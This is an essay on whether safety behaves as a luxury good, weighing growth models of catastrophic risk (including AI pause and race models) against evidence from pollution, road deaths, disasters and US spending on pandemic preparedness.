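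AI creates both state risk and step risk, as Gan (2026) calls them in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A model in use creates state risk because every month gives it new opportunities to cause harm. Training a stronger model creates step risk, which depends on how much more capable the new model is, not on how long the training takes. Slower progress therefore leaves step risk unchanged and adds months of state risk, unless people use the extra time to make the models safer.

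### Is the danger temporary?

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord, among others, have argued that humanity is living through a "time of perils". On this view, humanity has recently become able to destroy itself, but if it survives the next few generations, the danger will pass.

If catastrophic risk eventually falls, as the hypothesis predicts, prevention now is worth far more than if risk stays constant. Under a constant hazard, removing all risk for one year adds one year to humanity's expected future, whatever the hazard's level. At 1% a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and removing one year's risk adds 1% of that. At 0.1%, it can expect 1,000 years, and the gain is 0.1% of that. But if the hazard is 1% this year and 0.001% in every later year, humanity can expect about 100,000 years if it survives this one, so removing this year's risk adds about 1,000 years.

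*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. The case can recover if the danger is temporary, but Thorstad thinks supporters have given little reason to believe that it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree, and they offer their model as a reason. In their model, if safety is a luxury and γ is high enough, the danger will pass because people will be rich enough to pay to end it.

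According to *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils but does not accept it. In the 2020 version of the model, consumption drives the risk, so a society can make itself safer by consuming less. But the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. Someone who knows how to engineer a deadly virus can do so even if everyone else consumes less.

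Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this criticism. Technology now raises the hazard directly, and the planner can spend resources on protection as well as restrict risky production. This answers the criticism for dangers that money can reduce. For example, if a richer society can screen every order for synthetic DNA and develop vaccines within weeks, it can tolerate having more people who know how to make viruses.

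But the reply depends on β exceeding α, which Thorstad in effect doubts for the worst technologies. If each advance adds more danger than the safety spending it funds can remove, the hazard never falls, however much people value their lives. Whether β exceeds α depends on facts about biology, weapons and computer security, which economic theory can't settle. It may also vary between technologies, and a single technology with α above β could be enough to make a catastrophe inevitable.

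### One planner for the whole world

The model has a single planner who chooses the best policy for everyone. The researcher Carl Shulman considers this its main weakness, according to a comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, because it treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world about how much danger to accept. Real governments and companies compete, and each bears only part of the harm from the risks it takes.

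Competition can reverse the effect of wealth. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build AI with human-level abilities. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe once it arrives changes direction when the market passes a certain size. Above that same size, companies keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because stopping would only let a rival win.

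Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results assume optimal policy. They argue that slower growth would lower cumulative risk only if policy failed severely and for a long time. A planner who acts late but eventually weighs consumption properly against safety will still bring the hazard down, and growth makes this happen sooner. A government that counts only part of the benefits of prevention would likewise act later than it should.

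If the world never took any precautions, the hazard in the simulation would grow with technology forever, and a catastrophe would be certain whether growth was fast or slow. Humanity's chance of survival would drop to 37% after about 149 years if technology grew by 2% a year, and after about 45 years if it grew by 10%. Because faster growth can bring the catastrophe a century closer, people who doubt that governments will ever respond have a reason to prefer slower growth, even in a model designed to show the dangers of slow growth.

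Some commentators have read the paper as a case against restraint. The Faster, Please! newsletter post *AI acceleration* concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. 2PM recommends steering and reinforcement over braking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly reject part of this reading. They support strict regulation of how people use dangerous technology, and growth makes the world safer in their model largely because it brings such regulation sooner. In the simulation, society eventually gives up most of the consumption its technology would allow, and very few opponents of AI regulation have anything like this in mind.

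### Technologies that arrive in a different order

The model also treats technology as a single quantity, so faster progress brings every invention sooner but in the same order. But a country can speed up vaccine research without speeding up research on how to make pathogens more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that such choices may reduce risk more than any change in the overall speed of progress.

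They also give an example in which faster progress is fatal. Suppose safety measures improve at a fixed pace, regardless of other technology, and reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/time². Cumulative risk is then finite if dangerous technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time. Otherwise, it is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Accelerating the dangerous technology alone can therefore eliminate a world's chance of survival.

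AI might resemble this example, since researchers may need time to learn how to control a system before companies build a more powerful one. Gan derives a condition for when a short pause in AI development lowers the total risk:

knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > monthly hazard of standing still

In Gan's main scenario, 18 months of AI development at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of safety research at the start prevents far more risk than it adds, because the models in use are not yet very dangerous and most of the risk lies ahead. A one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the company moves the computing power it used to develop stronger models into safety research. By the 16th month, pausing does more harm than good, because the existing models are already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge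 could make safer. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, a pause only adds to the time people are exposed to existing models. These figures come from judgments by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

Gan's model also differs on when safety efforts should come. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, giving up consumption this year lowers only this year's hazard, so the planner can wait until people are rich. Gan's model favours early effort because safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects against all later dangers. In one comparison, a company that devotes a steady 15% of its computing power to safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Devoting 26% early on and 5% later reduces it to 52% at the same total cost to customers. If safety depends on knowledge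 that takes years to build, a society that waits until it is rich to pay for prevention will miss the period when prevention is cheapest.

### If curvature is below 1

Most VSL estimates for rich countries imply a γ below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Chetty's research on working hours, along with two older papers, to support a γ above 1, but Chetty's average estimate was below 1.

With a γ of 0.8 and the other parameters unchanged, the planner still gives up a growing share of possible consumption, and the hazard still stops rising, but it settles at 0.2% a year. From then on, civilisation lasts about 500 more years on average and has a 14% chance of lasting another 1,000. A catastrophe is certain eventually, so growth can't affect whether it happens.

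Growth can still affect when a catastrophe happens, and may bring it sooner. If the world stagnated at today's hazard of 0.11% a year, it could expect to last about 900 years. Growth would lead to a hazard of 0.2%, which shortens that expectation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life in this case. Very fast growth would do better than slow growth, because it makes the future more valuable and the planner more careful, but at 10% growth a year the hazard would settle at 0.11%, the same as under stagnation.

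The results for a world without safety policy do not depend on γ. If better technology makes the world safer by itself, for example because vaccines improve faster than pathogens, faster progress still raises the chance of survival. Permanent stagnation still ends in catastrophe if existing technology is dangerous. But if γ is below 1, wealth alone would not be enough to end the danger, and humanity would need safety to become cheaper or people to care more about the future.

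## Pollution, road deaths and natural disasters in richer countries

There is no record of how extinction risk changes as countries get richer, so economists can't test the models in the previous section directly. The closest evidence comes from air pollution, road crashes, storms and floods. As countries industrialised, several of these harms grew worse and later declined. The decline supports the luxury argument only if it happened because people chose to spend more of their income on safety, but many other things changed at the same time.

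### The environmental Kuznets curve

An environmental Kuznets curve is a pattern in which pollution rises with income per person and then falls once income passes a turning point. *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2017) traces the idea to a 1991 study of the North American Free Trade Agreement by Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger. Critics of the agreement feared that economic growth would damage Mexico's environment. Grossman and Krueger replied that several air pollutants in cities around the world peaked at roughly the income Mexico had already reached.

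In their better-known 1995 paper, *Economic Growth and the Environment*, Grossman and Krueger used 14 measures of air and river quality from an international monitoring network. These included sulfur dioxide and smoke in cities, and sewage bacteria, oxygen and heavy metals in rivers. Sulfur dioxide peaked at an income of about $4,100 per person and smoke at about $6,200. Most measures began to improve before income reached $8,000 in 1985 dollars, or roughly $24,000 in today's prices. Grossman and Krueger found no evidence that the environment steadily deteriorates as countries grow.

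The economist Wilfred Beckerman went much further in 1992, arguing that getting rich was probably the only way for most countries to attain a decent environment. Whether that conclusion follows depends on why pollution falls as countries get richer.

### Demand for clean air

One common explanation, according to *Are Environmental Kuznets Curves Misleading Us?* (2018), is that the environment is a luxury good. The best-known model of this idea is in Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998). In it, a poor country uses only the dirtiest technology because it can't spare any consumption. Above a threshold income, it starts to give up some consumption for cleaner production.

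The equations are close to those that Trammell and Aschenbrenner later used for extinction risk. Consumption is A·x and pollution is A·x^β, with A and x defined as before. The table shows the model's results for a country whose technology improves tenfold after it reaches the threshold, assuming that β is 2 and that harm is proportional to pollution.

| Curvature | Share of possible consumption given up | Pollution (at the threshold = 1) |
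|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 54% | 2.2 |
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 68% | 1 |
| γ = 2 | 78% | 0.46 |

In Stokey's model, pollution falls with growth only if γ is above 1, as the luxury argument would suggest. Stern reports a more general result from work by Roberto Pasten and Eugenio Figueroa, that pollution falls with growth if γ multiplied by the ease of substitution is above 1. The ease of substitution measures how readily producers can replace polluting inputs with others, and it equals 1 in Stokey's model. If γ is 0.8, the ease of substitution must exceed 1.25 for pollution to fall, so even a society with a fairly low γ may clean up if it has good alternatives to the dirty technology.

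Stokey's model does not fit the American record well. It implies that a country has to give up a growing share of its income to keep pollution falling, but Brock and Taylor point out in *The Green Solow model* that pollution in the United States fell substantially while the cost of controlling it stayed a small share of GDP, with little upward trend. The model also implies that emissions per dollar of output start to fall at the same time as total pollution, and Brock and Taylor report that American data strongly contradict this. Stern adds that many developing countries adopt environmental policies long before they are rich, whereas in the model they do nothing below the income threshold.

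Brock and Taylor's model keeps the share of output spent on pollution control constant. Pollution can still rise and then fall, even if people don't care more about clean air as they get richer, because a poor economy grows quickly at first and then slows, while emissions per unit of output keep declining.

Surveys of what people would pay for a better environment also give little support to the luxury explanation. Moritz Drupp and colleagues combined 735 estimates from 396 surveys about forests, wildlife, clean water and other natural benefits, and put the income elasticity of willingness to pay at around 0.6. At that elasticity, people ten times richer would pay about four times as much for the same improvement, which is a 60% smaller share of their income. The elasticity is close to the lower estimates for the VSL in rich countries. As with the VSL, spending could still grow faster than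 income if many worthwhile projects cost only slightly more than people are now willing to pay.

### Cheaper clean-up

Andreoni and Levinson (2001), in *The simple analytics of the environmental Kuznets curve*, showed that pollution can rise and then fall without any luxury effect. In their model, people divide their income between consumption, C, and cleaning up, E:

pollution = C − C^a · E^b

The first term is the pollution that consumption creates, and the second is the amount people remove. If a and b add up to more than 1, cleaning up has increasing returns, so doubling both the pollution and the effort more than doubles the amount removed. Andreoni and Levinson compare this to sweeping a floor. Someone who sweeps for two hours over dust two centimetres thick may remove four times as much as someone who sweeps for one hour over dust one centimetre thick.

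The next table sets a and b at 1, which exaggerates the effect but keeps the arithmetic simple. It also assumes that each extra dollar of consumption is worth the same as the last and that each unit of pollution does the same harm.

| Income (poorest = 1) | Share of income spent on cleaning up | Share of pollution removed | Remaining pollution (poorest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 1 |
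| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 0 |

In a model where people spend half their income on cleaning up pollution, however rich they are, a clean environment is not a luxury good. Pollution still disappears, because each dollar spent on cleanup removes more of it as the economy grows. A fall in some harm as countries get richer is therefore poor evidence that people are spending a larger share of their income on preventing it.

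Engineering data suggest that pollution control has increasing returns to scale for some pollutants. In a 1978 EPA study, removing 90% of the sulfur dioxide from high-sulfur coal smoke cost 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at a small boiler but only 0.8 cents at one 40 times larger. Richer countries also tend to have larger power plants and oil refineries. In American data from 1977 to 1994, larger industries spent proportionally less on pollution control. However, control costs in the same data grew relative to output over time, which complicates Brock and Taylor's argument.

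Some protection against catastrophes has similar economies of scale. A telescope that looks for dangerous asteroids costs the same whether it protects a large economy or a small one, and a new vaccine has to be developed only once. A much richer world could buy more of this protection without spending a larger share of its income. The cost of monitoring laboratories, however, rises with their number, since each needs its own inspections.

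Andreoni and Levinson reject the conclusion that growth makes regulation unnecessary. When their model includes many people, each person ignores the harm their pollution does to others. Pollution still rises and then falls as income grows, but it is too high at every income level.

### Dirty industry moving abroad

Rich countries might also become cleaner by closing their steelworks and importing steel. If this were the main reason they became cleaner, growth would move pollution to other countries without reducing it. Andreoni and Levinson note that today's poorest countries could not do the same, because no poorer countries would be left to take their factories.

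The evidence that rich countries cut their emissions by moving polluting production abroad is weak. Stern cites several studies that found this played little or no role. Rich countries do import goods whose production causes a lot of pollution, but this is partly because poorer countries make the same goods with dirtier methods. Most of the reductions came from changes at factories and power plants, especially the use of equipment designed to cut emissions.

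### Statistical problems with the curve

Stern's main objection is that the curve depends heavily on the data and methods used. Early studies used data mostly from rich countries. Stern and Michael Common estimated that the turning point for sulfur dioxide emissions was about $9,000 when they included only rich countries, but over $100,000 when they included a wider range. William Harbaugh and colleagues re-examined an updated version of Grossman and Krueger's data and found that reasonable changes in method moved the turning points or removed them.

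Income and pollution also both follow long trends, and unrelated series with long trends often appear connected. Stern describes a simulation in which two researchers generated random series of this kind and found an apparent environmental Kuznets curve in 40% of cases.

Stern and several co-authors avoided this problem by comparing growth rates over decades. They estimated how much faster emissions grew in countries whose incomes grew faster, after allowing for each country's starting level of pollution, climate, energy resources and other differences. The table gives results for a country with average characteristics. The second column of results shows the yearly change in pollution if the economy does not grow.

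| Pollutant | Change when income rises by 1% | Yearly change without growth | Estimated turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | +0.89% | No clear change | $2.6 million |
| Sulfur dioxide | +0.85% | −1.0% | $101,000 |
| Greenhouse gases from industry and energy | +0.85% | −1.0% | None |
| Greenhouse gases from farming and land use | +0.45% | −1.5% | None |
| Fine particles in the air | +0.21% | No clear change | $67,000 |

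The margins of error for the turning points are larger than the turning points themselves, so the data do not show that growth alone ever reduces these pollutants. Growth raises sulfur dioxide emissions, while something else, probably better technology and regulation, lowers them by about 1% a year. Emissions therefore fall slightly if income grows by 1% a year, but rise by about 4% a year if it grows by 6%. According to Stern, this is why pollution has fallen in rich countries, which grow slowly, and risen in middle-income countries, which grow fast.

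By the same arithmetic, if AI made such a country grow by 10% a year and cleaner technology kept arriving at the old pace, its sulfur dioxide emissions would double in about nine years. AI might also speed up clean technology. Emissions would then depend less on how high incomes were and more on whether clean technology improved faster than the economy grew.

### Carbon dioxide

Sulfur dioxide and smoke mostly harm people near the source, so a government that reduces them helps its own citizens within a few years. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world and stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so most of the benefit from one country's reductions goes to people in other countries and future generations. In this respect, carbon dioxide resembles many catastrophic risks much more closely than smog does.

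Researchers disagree about whether carbon dioxide follows the curve. *Economic growth and environmental quality*, an early meta-analysis of 588 estimates, found no support for a curve for greenhouse gases. Leal and Marques, in *The evolution of the environmental Kuznets curve hypothesis assessment*, reviewed more than 200 articles from 1998 to 2022 and concluded that the results depend on the mathematical form researchers choose. Freire-González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond (2024), in *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions*, used data from 164 countries, some going back to 1822. They found that the link between income and emissions per person has weakened but is still positive globally.

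Newer research is more favourable to the curve. Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Kuznets curve and green regulation*, analysed about 190 countries from 1989 to 2022 and found that emissions start to fall once income reaches about $25,000 per person. Bruegel's summary of this research, *Yes, there is an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2025), adds that emissions fall faster beyond that point in countries with strong climate policies.

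Amoroso, García-Martos and Koopman (2026), in *A Dynamic Nonlinear Panel Decomposition Model for the Global Environmental Kuznets Curve*, studied 15 large economies from 1980 to 2019. Their model separates a common curve relating income to emissions from trends specific to each country, such as France's switch to nuclear power and Britain's replacement of coal with gas. They estimate that emissions per person peak at an income of about $38,000. When they allow Europe's curve to differ, emissions peak at about $30,000 in Europe and $44,000 elsewhere. They suggest that Europe's stricter climate policies explain the gap.

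This result depends on a limit that the researchers place on the country trends. Without it, the trends account for almost all the changes in emissions, and the estimates of the common curve become implausible. Some limit is reasonable, because the model could not otherwise separate the trends from the curve. But the need for a limit means that the data alone do not show how much of the decline came from higher income and how much from events like the French nuclear programme.

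Emissions in several rich countries have clearly fallen, even after allowing for imports. The Global Carbon Project, a research network, estimates that emissions produced in Britain have more than halved per person since 1990, to a little under 5 tonnes a year. Consumption-based emissions, which come from making everything British people consume, wherever it was made, have fallen by about a third, to roughly 7 tonnes. Consumption-based emissions in the United States are about 15 tonnes per person, about a tenth higher than the emissions produced there, while China's are about 8 tonnes, about a tenth lower than the emissions produced there.

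Despite these reductions, the average American still emits about three times as much as the average person worldwide. Global emissions are also still rising, from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. Even if yearly emissions peaked, the harm would continue, because carbon dioxide keeps accumulating until emissions are close to zero.

### The ozone layer

Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every member of the United Nations has joined. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments agreed on the treaty two years later. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, the ozone layer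 should recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can prevent a slow, global harm, but rising incomes explain little of this success, since they grew only modestly between the first warning and the agreement. The benefits were unusually large relative to the costs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports American government estimates from the 1980s that the controls would cost the United States $21 billion. Even if it had acted alone, the country would have gained about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers. Few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and substitutes were already being developed.

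Wealth helped bring poorer countries into the agreement. They received ten extra years to comply and money from a fund that rich countries financed. This suggests one way a richer world could buy safety that no country can provide alone, if the price is low enough.

### Road deaths

Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, found a similar rise and fall in deaths on the road. They split the death rate into two parts:

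deaths per person = vehicles per person × deaths per vehicle

Suppose a poor country has 20 vehicles per 1,000 people and 50 road deaths a year per 10,000 vehicles. Its road death rate is 10 per 100,000 people. If the country gets richer and has 200 vehicles per 1,000 people but only 12 deaths per 10,000 vehicles, the rate rises to 24 per 100,000 people. If it later has 600 vehicles per 1,000 people and 2 deaths per 10,000 vehicles, the rate falls to 12 per 100,000.

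Kopits and Cropper used data from 1963 to 1999 to estimate that road deaths per person start to fall at an average income of $8,600 in 1985 dollars, or about $26,000 today. People keep buying more vehicles as they get richer, so the decline comes entirely from fewer deaths per vehicle.

Cropper and Kopits (2008), in *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?*, studied 32 countries and found that the decline in road deaths was mainly due to greater safety for pedestrians. This weakens the link to the argument that safety is a luxury good. Separate pavements and lower speed limits protect pedestrians, but many people who once walked now drive, which also reduces pedestrian deaths.

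Income also doesn't explain some large differences in road death rates. In 2023 about 12 of every 100,000 Americans died on the road, compared with fewer than 3 in Britain and Sweden, although Americans are richer. Forecasts based on income were inaccurate too. Kopits and Cropper expected global road deaths to rise by about 66% between 2000 and 2020, rising 147% in India and falling 28% in rich countries. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people died on the road worldwide in 2021, 5% fewer than in 2010.

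### Natural disasters

Storms and earthquakes are closer to catastrophes than pollution and road deaths are, because they are rare and kill many people at once. In his 2005 paper *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, the economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones, but far fewer people died in them. Kahn calculated that if income per person in a country of 100 million rose from $2,000 to $14,000, about 764 fewer people would die in disasters each year. Democracies and countries with less inequality also had fewer deaths.

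Three years later, Derek Kellenberg and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak found that the danger from natural disasters can rise with income before it falls. In *Does Rising Income Increase or Decrease Damage Risk from Natural Disasters?*, they estimated that it peaks at incomes of about $5,000 per person for floods, $4,700 for windstorms and $3,400 for landslides. As poor countries develop, people move to coasts and crowded cities, accepting greater danger in return for better-paid work. They don't spend much on protection until later. Kellenberg and Mobarak found no such rise for earthquakes or extreme temperatures, where people's choices have less effect on their exposure.

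This pattern fits the luxury argument quite well, since people first trade safety for income and then do the reverse. But a country doesn't have to be rich to prevent most deaths. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, and another killed about 140,000 in 1991. After the country built shelters and a warning system, a powerful cyclone in 2007 killed fewer than 5,000. Bangladesh was still poor, and foreign donors paid part of the cost of these protections.

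### Income, institutions and technology

The effect of income is hard to separate from the effects of regulation and democracy, because income may cause both. If richer voters demand stricter rules on pollution, comparing only countries with equally strict rules leaves out this effect of wealth. But ignoring regulation means wrongly attributing its effects to income when strict rules come from a change of government or a new scientific discovery. Few of these studies have anything like the oil-price changes that Acemoglu and colleagues used to isolate the effect of income on health spending.

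Stern reports that poorer countries often adopt cleaner technology soon after rich ones do. Many had low-lead petrol by the early 1990s, for example. Their own incomes cannot explain this, but the wealth of the countries that developed the technology might. A society that AI made ten times richer than any today would have no richer country to copy, so it would have to develop its own protection against new dangers.

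Arrow and colleagues (1995), in *Economic Growth*, argued that environmental damage falls when institutions make people take account of the harm they do to others. The environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow, is evidence that this has happened in some cases, but not that it will happen in every case or soon enough to avoid irreversible harm. London cleaned its air after decades of deadly smog, but a civilisation could not correct its mistakes after going extinct.

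### Where catastrophic risks fit

The harms that fell most reliably were those that a government could reduce for its own citizens, and whose victims were visible soon afterwards.

| Harm | Who suffers | How soon | Can one government fix it? | Did it fall as incomes rose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and sulfur dioxide | Mostly people nearby | Days to years | Largely | Yes in rich countries, with regulation and better technology |
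| Road deaths | People in the same country | Immediately | Yes | Yes, after rising |
| Deaths in storms and floods | People in the affected area | Hours to weeks | Mostly | Yes, sometimes after rising |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Everyone | Years to decades | No, but large countries gain from acting alone | Yes, after a treaty |
| Carbon dioxide | Everyone, especially later generations | Decades to centuries | No | In some rich countries, but not worldwide |

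Richer countries can protect their own people better from pandemics, as they can from storms, because they can buy more hospitals, vaccines and stocks of masks. But an outbreak may start anywhere, and stopping it at the source is a global public good, like cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Pandemics kill within months, which should make action easier than for climate change, but severe ones are so rare that a government may never see the benefit of preparing.

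A nuclear war would, within hours, harm people far outside the countries that fought it. No government can remove the danger alone, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's warheads, could together reduce it a great deal. Protecting the ozone layer also involved a small number of countries, but companies could replace chlorofluorocarbons with other chemicals, whereas governments that rely on nuclear weapons for their security see no good substitute.

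Different AI accidents would belong in different parts of the table. A faulty medical system or self-driving car harms its users and people nearby, and one government can regulate it, so such accidents may well follow the same pattern as road deaths. A system that escaped human control could harm everyone, wherever its developer was based. One country could prevent this only if it had authority over every company able to build such a system. The harm could also come much faster than climate change, leaving little time for a society to become rich, notice the damage and respond.

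## What is spent on preventing catastrophes, and what would be justified

Budgets for preventing catastrophes are a more direct test of whether safety is a luxury good than evidence on familiar harms such as pollution and road deaths, although the budget records are short and patchy. In the United States, these budgets fall well short of what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. They have risen and fallen mainly with attacks, outbreaks and large one-off projects, while incomes have grown slowly.

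### A rule for how much to spend

In the paper behind his 2025 talk, Jones asked how much a society should spend to reduce a one-time risk of extinction from AI. The best amount follows a rule like the one for health spending:

prevention spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With a VSL of $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000, it is about 180. Jones guesses that effectiveness is at least 0.01 and assumes a risk of 1%. He multiplies 0.01 by 1% by 180 and suggests spending at least the resulting 1.8% of GDP.

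Jones's full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With a γ of 2, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%, the best share averages 8.1% of GDP. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

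In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount falls to zero if either the risk is lowered to 0.1% or spending is made a fifth as effective.

The large shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million. The equations include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Including all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best share of GDP is then zero at a risk of 1%, 8.3% at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. By the same reasoning, the 1.8% in the simple rule is a total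 for the decade, or about 0.18% of GDP a year, which is still around $55 billion a year for the United States.

Under the simple rule, if effectiveness and risk stay the same, the best share rises and falls with the value of life relative to consumption. On the luxury argument, with a γ of 2 and a value-of-life ratio of 6 today, a tenfold rise in consumption would raise the best share from 0.18% to about 2%. The share would stay at 0.18% if the VSL only kept pace with income, and would fall to about 0.06% if the VSL's income elasticity were 0.55.

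Jones supports his argument with a comparison to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020, mostly by staying away from work, shops and restaurants. He acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier model by Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow implied that people would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%.

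In his 2025 conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari points out that Covid-19 was clearly killing people and that the cost of avoiding it was well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. Many proposals for making AI safer also affect how it develops, so a society can't easily choose its safety budget separately from how much AI to build. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, since its trends are more predictable. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change.

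### A package of programmes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley start by adding up the costs of specific programmes that the US government could fund.

| Programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and other pandemic preparedness | $176 billion |
| A national network that looks for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122 billion |
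| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Stronger support for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord imply that the chance is now about 1.85% per decade.

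Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At a VSL of $7 million, the lowest that the US Department of Transportation uses, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on special concern for future generations. It also doesn't count benefits to people in other countries.

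With these cautious figures, the package is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. No experiment can show whether it would. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine 1,000 versions of the next decade and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Assuming that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are 20 times the costs.

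The case for pandemic programmes is more secure, because it can be based on a disaster that has already happened. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens once a century, the yearly chance is 1%, and lowering it to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the yearly cost of the pandemic programmes in the package, which is about $30 billion.

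The whole package costs $40 billion a year, which is 0.14% of US GDP, or about $1,400 per $1 million of GDP. The comparisons below use dollars per $1 million of GDP because most actual budgets for preventing catastrophes are too small to read easily as percentages.

### Pandemics

The biggest rise in American spending on biological threats came when incomes were barely growing. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists, and five people died. According to the UPMC Center for Biosecurity, a research group, federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from about $0.6 billion that year to about $4 billion in 2002. Relative to GDP, spending rose from about $60 to $370 per $1 million.

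Some of the programmes from those years have since shrunk. Federal grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies were worth about $515 million a year in the early 2000s, or $45 per $1 million of GDP. In 2026 they are worth $240 million, or less than $8 per $1 million of GDP.

US funding for vaccines and drugs against emerging diseases has likewise come mainly from emergency bills passed after the Ebola, Zika and Covid-19 outbreaks, according to GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research.

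Covid-19 is the best test, since it killed over a million Americans and cost far more than any preparedness budget. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not approve it. In a March 2024 spending package, Congress took back $4.3 billion of unspent Covid-19 money (Axios, 2024), while giving small increases to some preparedness programmes.

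The next table shows the combined budget of two of these programmes, both run by a federal agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. Project BioShield supports the last stages of development and buys the products. The figures come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026).

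| Fiscal year | BARDA and BioShield | Per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.77 billion | $64 |
| 2024 | $1.84 billion | $63 |
| 2025 | $1.84 billion | $60 |
| 2026 | $1.90 billion | $59 |
| 2027 (president's request) | $1.49 billion | $44 |

The budget has grown a little since 2023, but more slowly than the economy. For 2027 the president has also proposed ending the hospital grants and the Medical Reserve Corps, which costs about $6 million a year and, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, has more than 260,000 volunteers. The same request adds $325 million for a programme that stores the ingredients of essential medicines. Congress may not agree to the cuts. For 2026 the president asked for $2.8 billion for the whole agency, and Congress provided $3.7 billion, or about $115 per $1 million of GDP.

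The government's own experts think much more spending is necessary. ASPR's *PHEMCE Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that BARDA's programmes, including BioShield and pandemic flu, need $13.7 billion in 2027, but the president requested $1.8 billion. Over three years, the estimated need is $33.2 billion, whereas CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* calculates that funding at the 2026 level would provide $5.3 billion. Agencies have an interest in asking for more money, but part of the gap is easy to verify. The budget for the national stockpile has not kept up with the cost of the products it is supposed to hold, according to ASPR (2026).

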